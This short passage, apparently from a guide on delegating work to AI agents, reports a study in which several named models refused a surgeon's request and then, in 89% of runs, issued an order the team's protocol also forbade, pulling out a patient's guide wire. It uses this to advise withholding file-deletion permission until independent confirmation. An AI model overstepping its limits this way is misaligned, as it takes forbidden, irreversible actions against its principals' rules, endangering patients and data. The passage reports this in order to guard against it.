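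Knowing the purpose can also give an agent a reason to break a rule. In one test from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, a surgeon asks the model to shock a patient who still has a guide wire in a vein. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 all refused. In 89% of their runs, they then gave an order that the team's protocol also prohibited, to pull the wire out so that they could give the shock. PicoShare's owner should therefore explain why the files are moving, but withhold permission to delete the old folder until something other than the agent confirms that every file arrived.
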